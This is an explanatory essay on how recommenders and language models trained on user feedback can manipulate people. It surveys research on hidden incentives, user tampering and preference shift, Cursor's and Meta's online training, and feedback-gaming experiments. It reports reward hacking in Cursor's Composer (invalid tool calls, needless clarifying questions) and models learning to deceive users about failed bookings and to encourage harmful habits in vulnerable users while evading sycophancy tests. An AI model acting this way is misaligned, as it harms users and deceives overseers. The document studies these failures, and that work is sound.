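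r<sub>t</sub> + γr<sub>t+1</sub> + γ²r<sub>t+2</sub> + …

where r<sub>t</sub> is the reward now and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. For a myopic learner γ is 0, which leaves only r<sub>t</sub>. If a story makes readers more excitable next week, it gets no credit for next week's clicks, so no update favours it for that reason. The headline bandits described earlier are myopic in this sense.

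This argument is about what training favours. A myopic recommender can still change people by accident, as Jiang and colleagues' simulated recommenders did, and as ordinary retraining did in the viewing-time example. But that retraining never arrived at the prediction that would have done better by making viewers less varied. Could anything lead a myopic learner to choices that succeed only because of how they change people?

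### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) investigated this question with very small experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in a system's inputs caused by its own outputs. For example, a news site might change who visits by driving moderate readers away, or change what the remaining readers want. The shift can also be the purpose of a system, as with a collision alarm, which is meant to reduce collisions.

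An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the learner's score. Krueger and colleagues call it revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would pick up that behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if not. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, a recommender scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive away readers who are harder to predict, but a short-sighted recommender may never learn to do so. It is hard to tell from a real system's behaviour whether an incentive is hidden, because a learner with too little data can also fail to pursue a revealed one. The researchers therefore designed two tests so simple that a revealed incentive should show up in behaviour.

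In the first example, the learner predicts two random numbers in every round, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best predictions for the current round are 0 and 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. Raising that prediction to just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected error now and removes the first number's variance from the next round's error. If both variances are 1, doing this every round gives an expected error of about 1.25 per round, compared with 2 for always predicting 0 and 0. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't learn to do this, because each update accounts only for how the current prediction affects the current error.

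The second test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which a player always scores more by defecting than by cooperating, although two cooperators each score more than two defectors. Here the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting adds 1/2 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next, so always cooperating earns 0 per step and always defecting earns −1/2. A myopic learner will defect, so defecting passes the test. Cooperating resembles giving up a click today to have a more profitable reader tomorrow.

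### Adding an outer loop

Plain myopic learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and compares them at regular intervals. At each comparison, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. This is an outer loop, a slower process that selects among whole learners.

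With large populations, the learners now often failed, making the distorted prediction in the first test and cooperating in the second, even though the reward and each learner's own training rule had not changed. They failed more often when the intervals between comparisons were shorter, which gave the outer loop more chances to select.

One explanation is that the outer loop accounts for longer-term effects. By the time it compares two learners, each learner's earlier moves have affected its rewards, and the cooperator has earned more. To check this, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that added up rewards over an interval. This loop produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.

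Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even when it compared learners after every step on that step's reward alone. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happened because a learner's current action is correlated with its previous one. A learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated last time too, so it tends to earn 0, while a habitual defector earns −1/2. Selecting for the highest immediate reward can therefore favour cooperators, even though cooperating lowers the immediate reward.

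The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, estimates the reward for each action, and when γ is 0 each estimate is an average of immediate rewards. If the learner had cooperated on the previous move half the time, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so it would defect. But a learner that mostly repeats itself gets the reward for cooperating mainly when its previous move was also to cooperate. When it switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 once and then −1/2 repeatedly, until defecting averages less than cooperating and it switches back.

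In three of the five plotted runs, myopic Q-learning kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time without any outer loop. This happened in ten of all 30 runs, and only when the learner started with an invented memory of defecting twice in a row and a previous move set to "cooperate". Without that start, it always defected. The result is fragile, but it shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

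### From the game to a recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network learned to predict which article a user would click. Users came back more often if the top article interested them, and seeing it made them slightly more interested in its topic. The audience would therefore change in any case, and the experiment tested whether an outer loop would make it change more.

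Population-based training, with 20 recommenders compared every ten steps, raised accuracy faster, but it also made the mix of users and their interests change faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of a single type of user.

Faster learning could explain some of this, so the researchers compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Those with an outer loop caused less shift than those without when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above. This suggests to the researchers that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because an audience that has shrunk to one type is also easier to predict. The pattern also depended on the simulation's settings, and held when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

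The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the outer loop is less likely to select the one that cooperated. In the two tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level of plain learners, although with ten learners and a comparison after every step, the swapped learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation.

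However, context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the shift in the recommender. The copies of the audience drifted apart, so a recommender that moved to a new copy served readers with different tastes. Real groups of readers would probably drift apart as well.

### Can an A/B test be the outer loop?

An A/B test also compares versions and keeps the better one. Suppose a news site tests two myopic rankers, A and B, that both have a 5% click rate on the first day. B's choices make its readers more inclined to click, which raises its click rate by 0.01 percentage points a day. A one-day test finds no difference between the rankers, but over 28 days B averages 5.135% and A averages 5%. With 100,000 independent visits a day to each ranker, the chance error in the difference is only about 0.02 points, so the longer test clearly detects B's advantage. The site therefore selects the ranker that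 changed its readers, even though neither was trained to look beyond the next click.

This can happen only if the same readers stay with the same ranker for the whole test. If the site reassigned them at random every morning, both rankers would benefit from the change that B had caused, much as in context swapping. The rankers must also differ enough in their lasting effects on people for this to show up among their other differences. Finally, whatever caused the difference must carry over to the next version, for example because the company keeps the winner's weights or the setting that produced them. If each new version starts afresh, a single test can pick a ranker that changes people, but the effect won't build up from test to test.

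The essay *Non-myopia stories* describes engineers' adjustments to a training process as a loose form of the same selection, but says they may be too weak to make a model far-sighted. That doubt is reasonable, because a test of two versions only picks one of two options, and many of the hundreds of tests that Spotify ran in a year were presumably about something other than how a ranker affects people. By contrast, Krueger and colleagues' outer loop compared as many as 1,000 learners at a time, sometimes after every step.

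Shorter tests would weaken the selection further, but they would also favour clickbait. Spotify checks whether people still use the service several weeks later, which should expose a version that gets more clicks at first and then drives people away. But a version that kept people by making the service harder to give up would also pass this check. Spotify would need to know why people stayed to distinguish that version from one that kept them by being better.

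### Learners that look ahead

The reassuring argument doesn't cover recommenders whose training counts later rewards. Some deployed systems already do this to some extent, including YouTube's, which counted several hours of later viewing.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) analyses this case with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. One path runs from a recommendation to a click and then to the reward, as the designers intended. Another runs from the recommendation to the user's opinions, then to later clicks and rewards. When a recommender can get more reward through the second path, it may learn user tampering, influencing people's opinions to increase long-term engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a policy exploits tampering if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would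 have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Whenever this user sees a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing ones rises, up to a maximum of 75%. They based this rule loosely on studies in which seeing a lot of content from the other side made people more partisan.

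The recommender used Q-learning with a discount factor (γ) of 0.999, and it learned a three-stage strategy for left-wing and right-wing users. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed articles from the opposite side, although few people clicked on them. By the second half, the user had become more partisan, and it showed them articles from their own side. It didn't use this strategy on centrists because it couldn't polarize them. It treated users the same way even when their starting preferences hadn't appeared in training.

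Showing the strong left user some right-wing articles first can produce more clicks overall. Suppose each one multiplies the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.2. Four are enough to reach the 75% limit. If the recommender then shows 26 left-wing articles, the expected total for the session is 4 × 0.1 + 26 × 0.75 = 19.9 clicks, compared with 12 if it shows left-wing articles throughout.

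The paper compares this with a simple policy that recommends at random for the first ten steps, then sticks with whatever has worked best. The simple policy earned similar rewards, and Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that other policies can do about as well without exploiting tampering. But the simple policy may have earned its reward partly by accidentally polarizing users. About three of its ten random articles would come from the opposing side, which at the same 1.2 rate would raise the left-wing user's chance of clicking to about 70%.

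### Measuring the shift before release

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that, before releasing a recommender, developers estimate how it would change people. Their method trains a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The network infers each person's changing preferences from these choices, and developers can then use it to simulate how people would respond to a new recommender.

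The researchers tested this on simulated users so they could compare the estimates with the true preferences. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130°. Users chose less randomly when their tastes were near 80° and especially 270°, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their tastes towards those directions. Users' tastes also tended to shift towards whatever they expected the recommender to offer.

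Carroll and colleagues compare a shift in users' tastes with two reference points they consider fairly safe, so that they can judge the shift without deciding which tastes are good. One is the user's original tastes, and the other is how those tastes would have developed under a recommender that chose at random, which the paper calls natural preference shift. They score the items people chose by the tastes people had at that moment and by each reference point, and they train a penalized recommender to do well on all three scores.

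| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes | Score by "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but its users were choosing things that had no value to them by their original tastes. An ordinary engagement dashboard would show only the first column, where this recommender looks best. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less far. The penalty worked well for the long-horizon recommender but reduced its engagement by about 30%, which would be a large loss for a company that competes for attention.

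These results came from recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves and scored with the users' true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues relied on the learned model instead, it still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one, but it underestimated the harm. Users' choices under the unpenalized long-horizon recommender, judged by their original tastes, scored 1.28 according to the model, but the true score was −0.08. A developer who used the model to set a limit on acceptable change could therefore approve a recommender that exceeds that limit.

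### Do recommenders make people more predictable?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and a co-author of Carroll's paper, argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that recommenders can succeed by making people's preferences more predictable instead of satisfying the ones they already have. Kasirzadeh and Evans say his concern is about reinforcement learning in particular, because it can take into account how today's recommendation will influence someone later.

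One difficulty with the claim is that companies generally reward engagement, not predictability. Somebody who ignores nearly every cycling video is very predictable but earns the company almost nothing from them. If their chance of clicking rises from 1% to 30%, each decision becomes harder to predict, but the company gets thirty times as many clicks. Predictability helped in Krueger and colleagues' recommender because the outer loop selected for accuracy, and in Carroll and colleagues' simulation because the researchers assumed that less random users would be more engaged. A more general version of the claim, that recommenders can gain by making people easier to engage, avoids this problem.

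The learner also has to be able to find the strategy. A single video may change someone's tastes only slightly, and the extra clicks may come weeks later, mixed with the effects of friends, the news and hundreds of other videos. A training process that ignores clicks after several hours can't credit the video for them. Kasirzadeh and Evans' recommender had a much easier problem, with three sources and an effect that increased its reward within 30 steps.

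There is little evidence from real users either way. All three groups of researchers programmed their simulated users to be influenced. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would manipulate people, and they wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice. The Facebook and Instagram experiments weren't designed to test whether training favours recommendations that change people. The simulations give good reason to think that a capable, far-sighted recommender would learn to change people if it could and if doing so increased its reward, but they don't show that the recommenders people use today have learned to do this.

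### Removing the incentive

One response is to keep the learner short-sighted. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest a system in which the part that represents the user's interests doesn't plan ahead, though parts that represent others, such as content creators, can. But the outer-loop experiments show that selecting among versions of a learner can undo its short-sightedness.

Another way to remove the incentive to change users is to reward predicted clicks instead of actual ones, although Kenton and colleagues pointed out that refitting the predictions to new data can bring the incentive back. Kasirzadeh and Evans note that without refitting, someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting a feed based on their old interests.

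Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the incentive to change users directly. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. People's political beliefs may be an example. Their method trains a recommender only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part. To do this, it calculates rewards as if people's preferences had developed as they would have after some default action.

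Suppose a clip about repairing a brake has a 40% chance of a click and doesn't affect the viewer's tastes, with 5 further clicks expected that week. A clip of a cyclist arguing with a driver has a 30% chance of a click, but it gives the viewer a taste for arguments that raises the expected further clicks to 6. Ordinary long-horizon training favors the argument clip, because its expected total is 6.3 clicks and the brake clip's is 5.4. A path-specific objective uses the default figure of 5 further clicks for both clips, so the brake clip scores higher, by 5.4 to 5.3.

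A path-specific objective gives a recommender no reason either to change people's preferences or to preserve them, whereas Carroll and colleagues' penalty gives it a reason to keep people close to the reference points. The recommender may still change preferences as a side effect, and Farquhar and colleagues say that the method is safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that influence nobody is aiming for is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while being pulled in many directions. Carroll and colleagues' myopic recommender changed people's preferences a lot without being trained to, which is a reason not to assume that tastes in general are stable.

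The calculation also depends on what the viewer would have clicked on if their tastes had developed differently, which nobody can observe. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments generally can't identify these effects beyond a single step. A developer would need a causal model of how people change, and any mistakes in that model would carry over into the reward.

Even with a perfect model, somebody has to decide which changes the recommender may take credit for. Farquhar and colleagues want to spare designers the job of writing down which preferences people should have, which is a real advantage, but the designers still choose what counts as delicate and what the default is. Most people would call it a benefit if the brake clip taught somebody to fix a bicycle and they went on to enjoy cycling, but not if the argument clip convinced somebody that drivers are the enemy. Both are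 changes in what a person wants to watch, so a method that treats all such changes as delicate will ignore the good one along with the bad one.

The default doesn't settle the question either. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare a recommender's effects with how people's tastes would develop if they could see and consider all the available content. Nobody can collect that data, so they use random recommendations instead. Their simulated users' tastes drifted under random recommendations too, towards the opposite side of the circle from where the other recommenders pushed them. A random feed reflects whatever the catalogue contains, so if half of it is arguments between cyclists and drivers, a growing taste for those arguments will count as natural.

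## How are language models updated from user behaviour?

A headline-testing tool can count how often people click on each headline, but a language model writes most of its answers afresh, so a user's reaction to one answer has to change how the model responds in many other situations. It is also hard to compare that reaction with reactions to other answers to the same request. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* points out that developers like to train on tasks they can replay, making many attempts from identical copies of the same starting point. A real request happens only once, so the developer sees the result of only one choice, as in a bandit problem.

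Cursor and Meta have handled this in different ways. The results below for both companies are their own figures.

### Cursor Tab

In the Cursor code editor, the Tab model predicts a programmer's next change whenever they type or move the cursor, and they can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

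Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward signal, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of success. Cursor can make the model more or less cautious by changing the two rewards. The real version also takes account of a suggestion's size. Without that, the model might earn twice as much by splitting one change into two suggestions.

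The update method belongs to the same family as YouTube's REINFORCE, so it also needs on-policy data. Cursor gets this data by releasing each new checkpoint quickly, whereas YouTube corrected for data from older versions. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Cursor handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests. Because training depends on these releases, Cursor can't leave all its testing until training is finished. Jackson and colleagues don't describe any test that a checkpoint has to pass before users get it.

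The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). For example, if programmers used to accept 300 of 1,000 suggestions, they would now accept about 303 of 790, and rejections would fall from 700 to 487. The benefit would mostly be fewer interruptions. The figures don't measure whether the accepted code was any better.

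### Cursor Composer

Composer, Cursor's model for larger jobs, reads files, runs commands and edits code. It learns mainly in simulated coding environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Cursor added training on real use because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the announcement to March 2026.

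In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) from people's interactions with the current checkpoint. It turns users' responses into reward signals and adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor then runs a set of evaluations on the new checkpoint, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, and deploys the checkpoint if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day. The signal is noisy, and Cursor needs large batches of data to make progress.

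In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the rate at which its edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give error ranges or say how long the tests ran. The first two measures may also overlap with the reward signal, in which case they show that training improved what it was designed to improve. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* covers a later version, Composer 2.5.

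Cursor also reports two cases of reward hacking. The first involved tool calls, the instructions a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor was discarding every training example with an invalid call, so Composer avoided negative reward when it began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Discarded examples cause no update, so they can't have directly reinforced the invalid calls. Penalties for failed attempts probably made valid calls less likely on hard tasks, which made invalid ones more likely. Jackson and colleagues describe the invalid calls as deliberate, but this explanation doesn't require intent. They fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures, but don't say how they discovered it.

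In the second case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so asking a question avoided the penalty for a bad edit. Suppose a good edit earned 1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good would have an expected reward of −0.2, so asking a question would score better. Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, which works as intended because a bad suggestion is worse than none. But somebody who asks Composer to fix a bug wants the bug fixed. Nothing in the reward made questions less attractive as they became more common, so the editing rate would have kept falling steeply. Staff caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the rate.

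### Do real users make reward hacking easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, since a model can exploit a flaw anywhere in the way Cursor collects and scores data. They argue that it is also harder to get away with, because a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving. If the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition, and each attempted hack reveals a flaw to fix.

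A programmer who keeps getting questions instead of code will probably complain or switch to another model, which no simulated test can do. But the reward may not capture what users want, and in both of Cursor's examples it didn't. Cursor explains the discovery of only one hack, which staff found by monitoring Composer's behaviour. The developers of a simulated environment can do that too. Users also can't object to something they haven't noticed. Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the edit removes a security check and nobody realizes for six months, the loop will already have counted it as a success.

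### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

Meta's loop is slower and has more people between the user and the update. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how the company improved the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model went through 15 versions, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight afterwards, which came out 19 to 41 days apart. Meta had made a public attempt in 2022 with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that its paper presents as a deployed agent that continually learns.

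For each version, Meta samples logged conversations after filtering them for privacy and safety. It limits any one character to 3% of the sample, so that the most popular characters don't dominate. Trained annotators then compare pairs of possible replies and choose the more engaging one. A reward model learns to give each reply a score, r, so that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

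If A scores one point higher than B, for example, the model expects annotators to choose A about 73% of the time.

The reward model helps Meta work with only one reaction per answer. Meta can generate several new replies to a logged message, score them all with the reward model, and keep the best for training if its score is high enough. After training on these examples, the chat model goes through reinforcement learning to raise its scores further. Each version seems to start again from Meta's Llama 3.1 model, so mainly data and reward models carry over from one version to the next.

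The reward model goes out of date quickly. When Nie and colleagues tested reward models on annotators' choices from later live chats, the models predicted only 50% to 55% of the choices correctly, which is close to guessing. Adding the new choices to the training data improved their accuracy, so Meta needed annotators throughout instead of labelling one large dataset at the start.

Signals from users have a smaller role. Meta trained models to predict several reactions but used only two of them, whether someone would continue the conversation within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up. These predictions help rank candidate replies for the training set. Nie and colleagues decided that the predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so training on it would encourage the kind of sycophancy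 OpenAI had to deal with after its GPT-4o update of April 2025. People also tend not to give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even when it leads to a better answer, so a model rewarded for thumbs-ups would ask too few questions. Composer's reward had the opposite effect and produced too many.

Using annotators removes some of the noise in user behaviour, but it doesn't add a separate view of what is good for users, because Meta asked the annotators which reply was more engaging. Meta applies a different standard in its safety checks. Before deployment, a version must pass automated evaluation and a review by red-teamers, who try to make it misbehave.

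### What happened to engagement?

Meta tested each version for seven days, usually sending 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one. Engagement breadth is roughly the share of days on which the average person used the characters. Depth is the average amount of use among people who used them at least once. A version could raise depth just by losing its most casual users, so the two figures should be read together.

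Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight launched versions raised engagement, with gains of up to 8.8% in breadth and, in a different version, 19.4% in depth. One of the seven, version 8, had a 0.38% fall in breadth, well within its margin of error, so six versions had gains on both measures. Some of the improvement came from a new feature, image generation, which was introduced in version 9 and by itself accounted for a 1.7% gain in breadth, about the same as that version's whole gain.

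The exception was version 12, in November 2024. Its breadth was almost unchanged (+0.05%) and its depth fell by 2.9%. In 70.7% of comparisons, an unusually high share, the reward model trained on user traffic had scored version 12's replies above the previous version's. The reward model trained on conversations with internal testers had done so in only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had exploited errors in the user-traffic reward model. Meta calculates these win rates offline, so it could have taken the disagreement as a warning before the launch. The paper doesn't say whether Meta withdrew the version, but the next one followed about six weeks later and raised both breadth and depth.

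Meta responded by treating disagreement between the two reward models as a warning sign and limiting win rates to 65%, with 60% as the ideal. Nie and colleagues say that later versions kept to these limits, but they report a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic for version 14, which also had the largest gain in breadth of any version. The limit is perhaps best understood as a rule of thumb based on one bad launch.

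In one experiment, Meta trained the same checkpoint twice, once on messages sent to the latest version of the model and once on messages sent to older versions. Training on the fresher messages gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Training on live conversations can also reinforce a model's habits, because a model tends to imitate the earlier turns in a conversation, and an earlier version wrote some of those turns. In another experiment, the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model so that it couldn't favour them, but the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps.

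### Learning from what users write

A written reply such as "No, it opened in 1932, and could you make it shorter?" contains far more information than a thumbs-down. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) sort the parts of such replies into three kinds: fixes, which any correct answer to the original request would need; refinements, which suit this user or task but not everyone; and parts with nothing to learn from, such as an unrelated new request. Fixes change the model's default behaviour, while refinements train a second component that decides whether a given answer needs adjusting. This keeps one person's liking for cooking analogies from affecting everyone's answers.

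The method first adds the correction to the input of a frozen copy of the model and records how this changes the probability of each next word. It then trains the model to produce the same probabilities without the correction. This requires no reward. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea in a loop. The model plays a game, writes down general lessons, learns to act on them without the notes, and then plays again. Over successive rounds it won more often, and by the third round its answers were about 30% shorter. But the method was tested on two text games, where the feedback accurately shows whether a move succeeded, and users' feedback isn't always accurate.

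In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters try 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night the model trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. The experiments compared different kinds of judge, usually with five runs of each, and measured the model's performance on separate tasks with a maximum score of 100.

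When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score averaged 55 after one week but 27 after two. In year-long runs where the model judged itself and also had access to the user's reaction, its score peaked at 52 around day 6 and finished at 5.

Kongsilp then tried a separate, frozen model that judged each attempt from the user's reaction alone. One version counted politeness as approval. In a typical case, the model bought nothing, and the customer thanked it warmly for trying, then left. Three of the five runs trained on one to three such failures on the first night, and their scores fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered. A stricter judge ignored any reaction that wasn't a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks but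 dropped to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though few of the attempts they learned from were failures. The cause is unknown. The strict judge accepted only about two attempts a day, but other runs had held their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

Reading users' reactions more accurately can't help if the users don't know what happened. In a second test, the model handled customer-service requests, and customers couldn't see whether it had made the right change in the company's database. The judge mostly interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. A larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from completing 23% of tasks to 4% in a month. When it trained only on true successes, it still fell to 13%, perhaps because most of those successes came from one type of task.

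All the users in these experiments were simulated, and in the shop the model mostly learned to complete purchases. A single polite customer couldn't ruin Composer, which learns from billions of tokens at a time. But a larger batch averages out only random errors. If most users thank a model when it fails in a way they can't see, training on more of their reactions will reinforce the failure. This is a problem for Cursor's argument about unforgiving users, at least where users can't check the work.

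Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do later, such as returning a product or cancelling a booking. Some companies are starting to sell tools for this. In January, Datawizz (2026) announced a service that can treat a reopened support ticket as a failure and an employee's edits to a suggested reply as a preference. The service includes tests before each release. The press release includes no results. A reopened ticket takes longer to arrive than a thank-you, but it is better evidence of whether the customer's problem was solved.

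The table compares the loops that Cursor, Meta and Kongsilp describe.

| System | Main signal | Cycle time | What the update changes | Who or what approves a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | 1.5 to 2 hours | The Tab model's weights | No approval step described |
| Cursor Composer | User responses, including what happens to edits | About 5 hours | All the model's weights | Evaluations including CursorBench; no human sign-off described |
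| Meta's CharacterFlywheel | Annotators' preferences, with user signals helping to select training data | About 3 to 6 weeks | A chat model built on Llama 3.1 | Automated safety evaluation and red-team review, alongside A/B tests |
| Kongsilp's shopping model (simulated users) | A judge's verdict on each attempt | One day | A small set of added weights | Nobody; each night's version starts work the next morning |

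## What goes wrong when language models are trained on user approval?

A thumbs-up shows that somebody liked an answer, but people can like answers that don't help them. Some of Kongsilp's shopping models got worse because a judge counted customers' politeness as approval. It would be more worrying if users sincerely approved because the model had learned to deceive them, or to encourage whatever they already wanted to do.

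*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls this feedback gaming and gives several reasons why it could raise a system's ratings. People like hearing that they are right, and they usually rate an answer before they have experienced its consequences. They also can't see everything a system does on their behalf. A few may reward harmful answers on purpose.

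### An update loop with simulated users

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained Meta model, and had it talk to simulated users in four settings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated about 128,000 opening situations, enough that the model never saw the same one twice.

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk | A user wants to give in to a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use | Encourage the habit |
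| Booking-assistance | A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | Claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Action-advice | A user is unsure about doing something risky, such as skipping medication | Play down the risks |
| Political-questions | A user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

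Another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rated the replies, except in the action-advice setting, where the researchers found it unrealistic and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instead. The researchers instructed the rating model to take the user's point of view and score each reply from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the rating model gave each one. For example, a 50% chance of a 7, a 30% chance of an 8 and a 20% chance of a 9 would give a reward of 7.7.

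In each round, the researchers treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the model on both with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes good examples more likely and bad ones less likely. KTO does not need two answers to the same request. The updated model then held the next round of conversations, so the data were on-policy, and the rounds continued until the scores stopped rising.

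Before this training, the model behaved acceptably almost everywhere, except in some of the action-advice cases and in its tendency to agree with people about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and kept getting more extreme. In one example from Williams and colleagues, a chef who had survived an overdose asked whether to take heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained model called it a great idea. In another, a restaurant's booking system was down, and the model congratulated a couple on an anniversary table that didn't exist.

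Nobody had shown the model how to do any of this. KTO explores only through random variation in the model's own replies, so the process must have begun with small differences between fairly ordinary answers. The slightly more encouraging answers got better scores, and each round of training started with the model from the previous round.

### Finding the users who can be manipulated

In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy, because many people would rather hear a hard truth. The researchers therefore ran the therapy setting again with two kinds of user. Notes described the "gameable" users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement. The other users, whose notes described them as independent, preferred sound advice.

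Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while behaving properly with everyone else. Some made-up ratings show why this can happen even when so few users are gameable. Suppose 98% of users give sound advice an 8 and encouragement a 3, while the other 2% give sound advice a 4 and encouragement a 9. Giving everyone sound advice earns an average of 7.92, and encouraging everyone earns 3.12. The best policy is to tell the two groups apart and give each what it rates higher, which earns 8.02. Average satisfaction would rise slightly, and a reviewer who read fifty random conversations would find about one that was harmful.

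Hiding the notes didn't solve the problem. In follow-up runs where half the users were gameable, the model could usually identify them from the way they wrote. When the researchers made the two groups' opening messages identical, the model used the rest of the conversation instead, though less accurately. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. In another run the groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to treat people who liked red as gameable. Real vulnerability won't match any single trait so closely, but the model can evidently use cues that a developer wouldn't think to remove.

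Training on paid annotators' ratings carries less of this risk. The model usually has no information about the annotator who will score its answer, so it can learn only the tricks that work on annotators in general.

### What the tests and filters missed

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people or agree with them regardless of the facts. In one test, the model gets quiz questions with a remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. In another, the user asks for comments on a poem or an argument and mentions having written it. They also ran a toxicity test, which checks how the model completes unfinished sentences. Even models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. With 2% gameable users, there was no difference.

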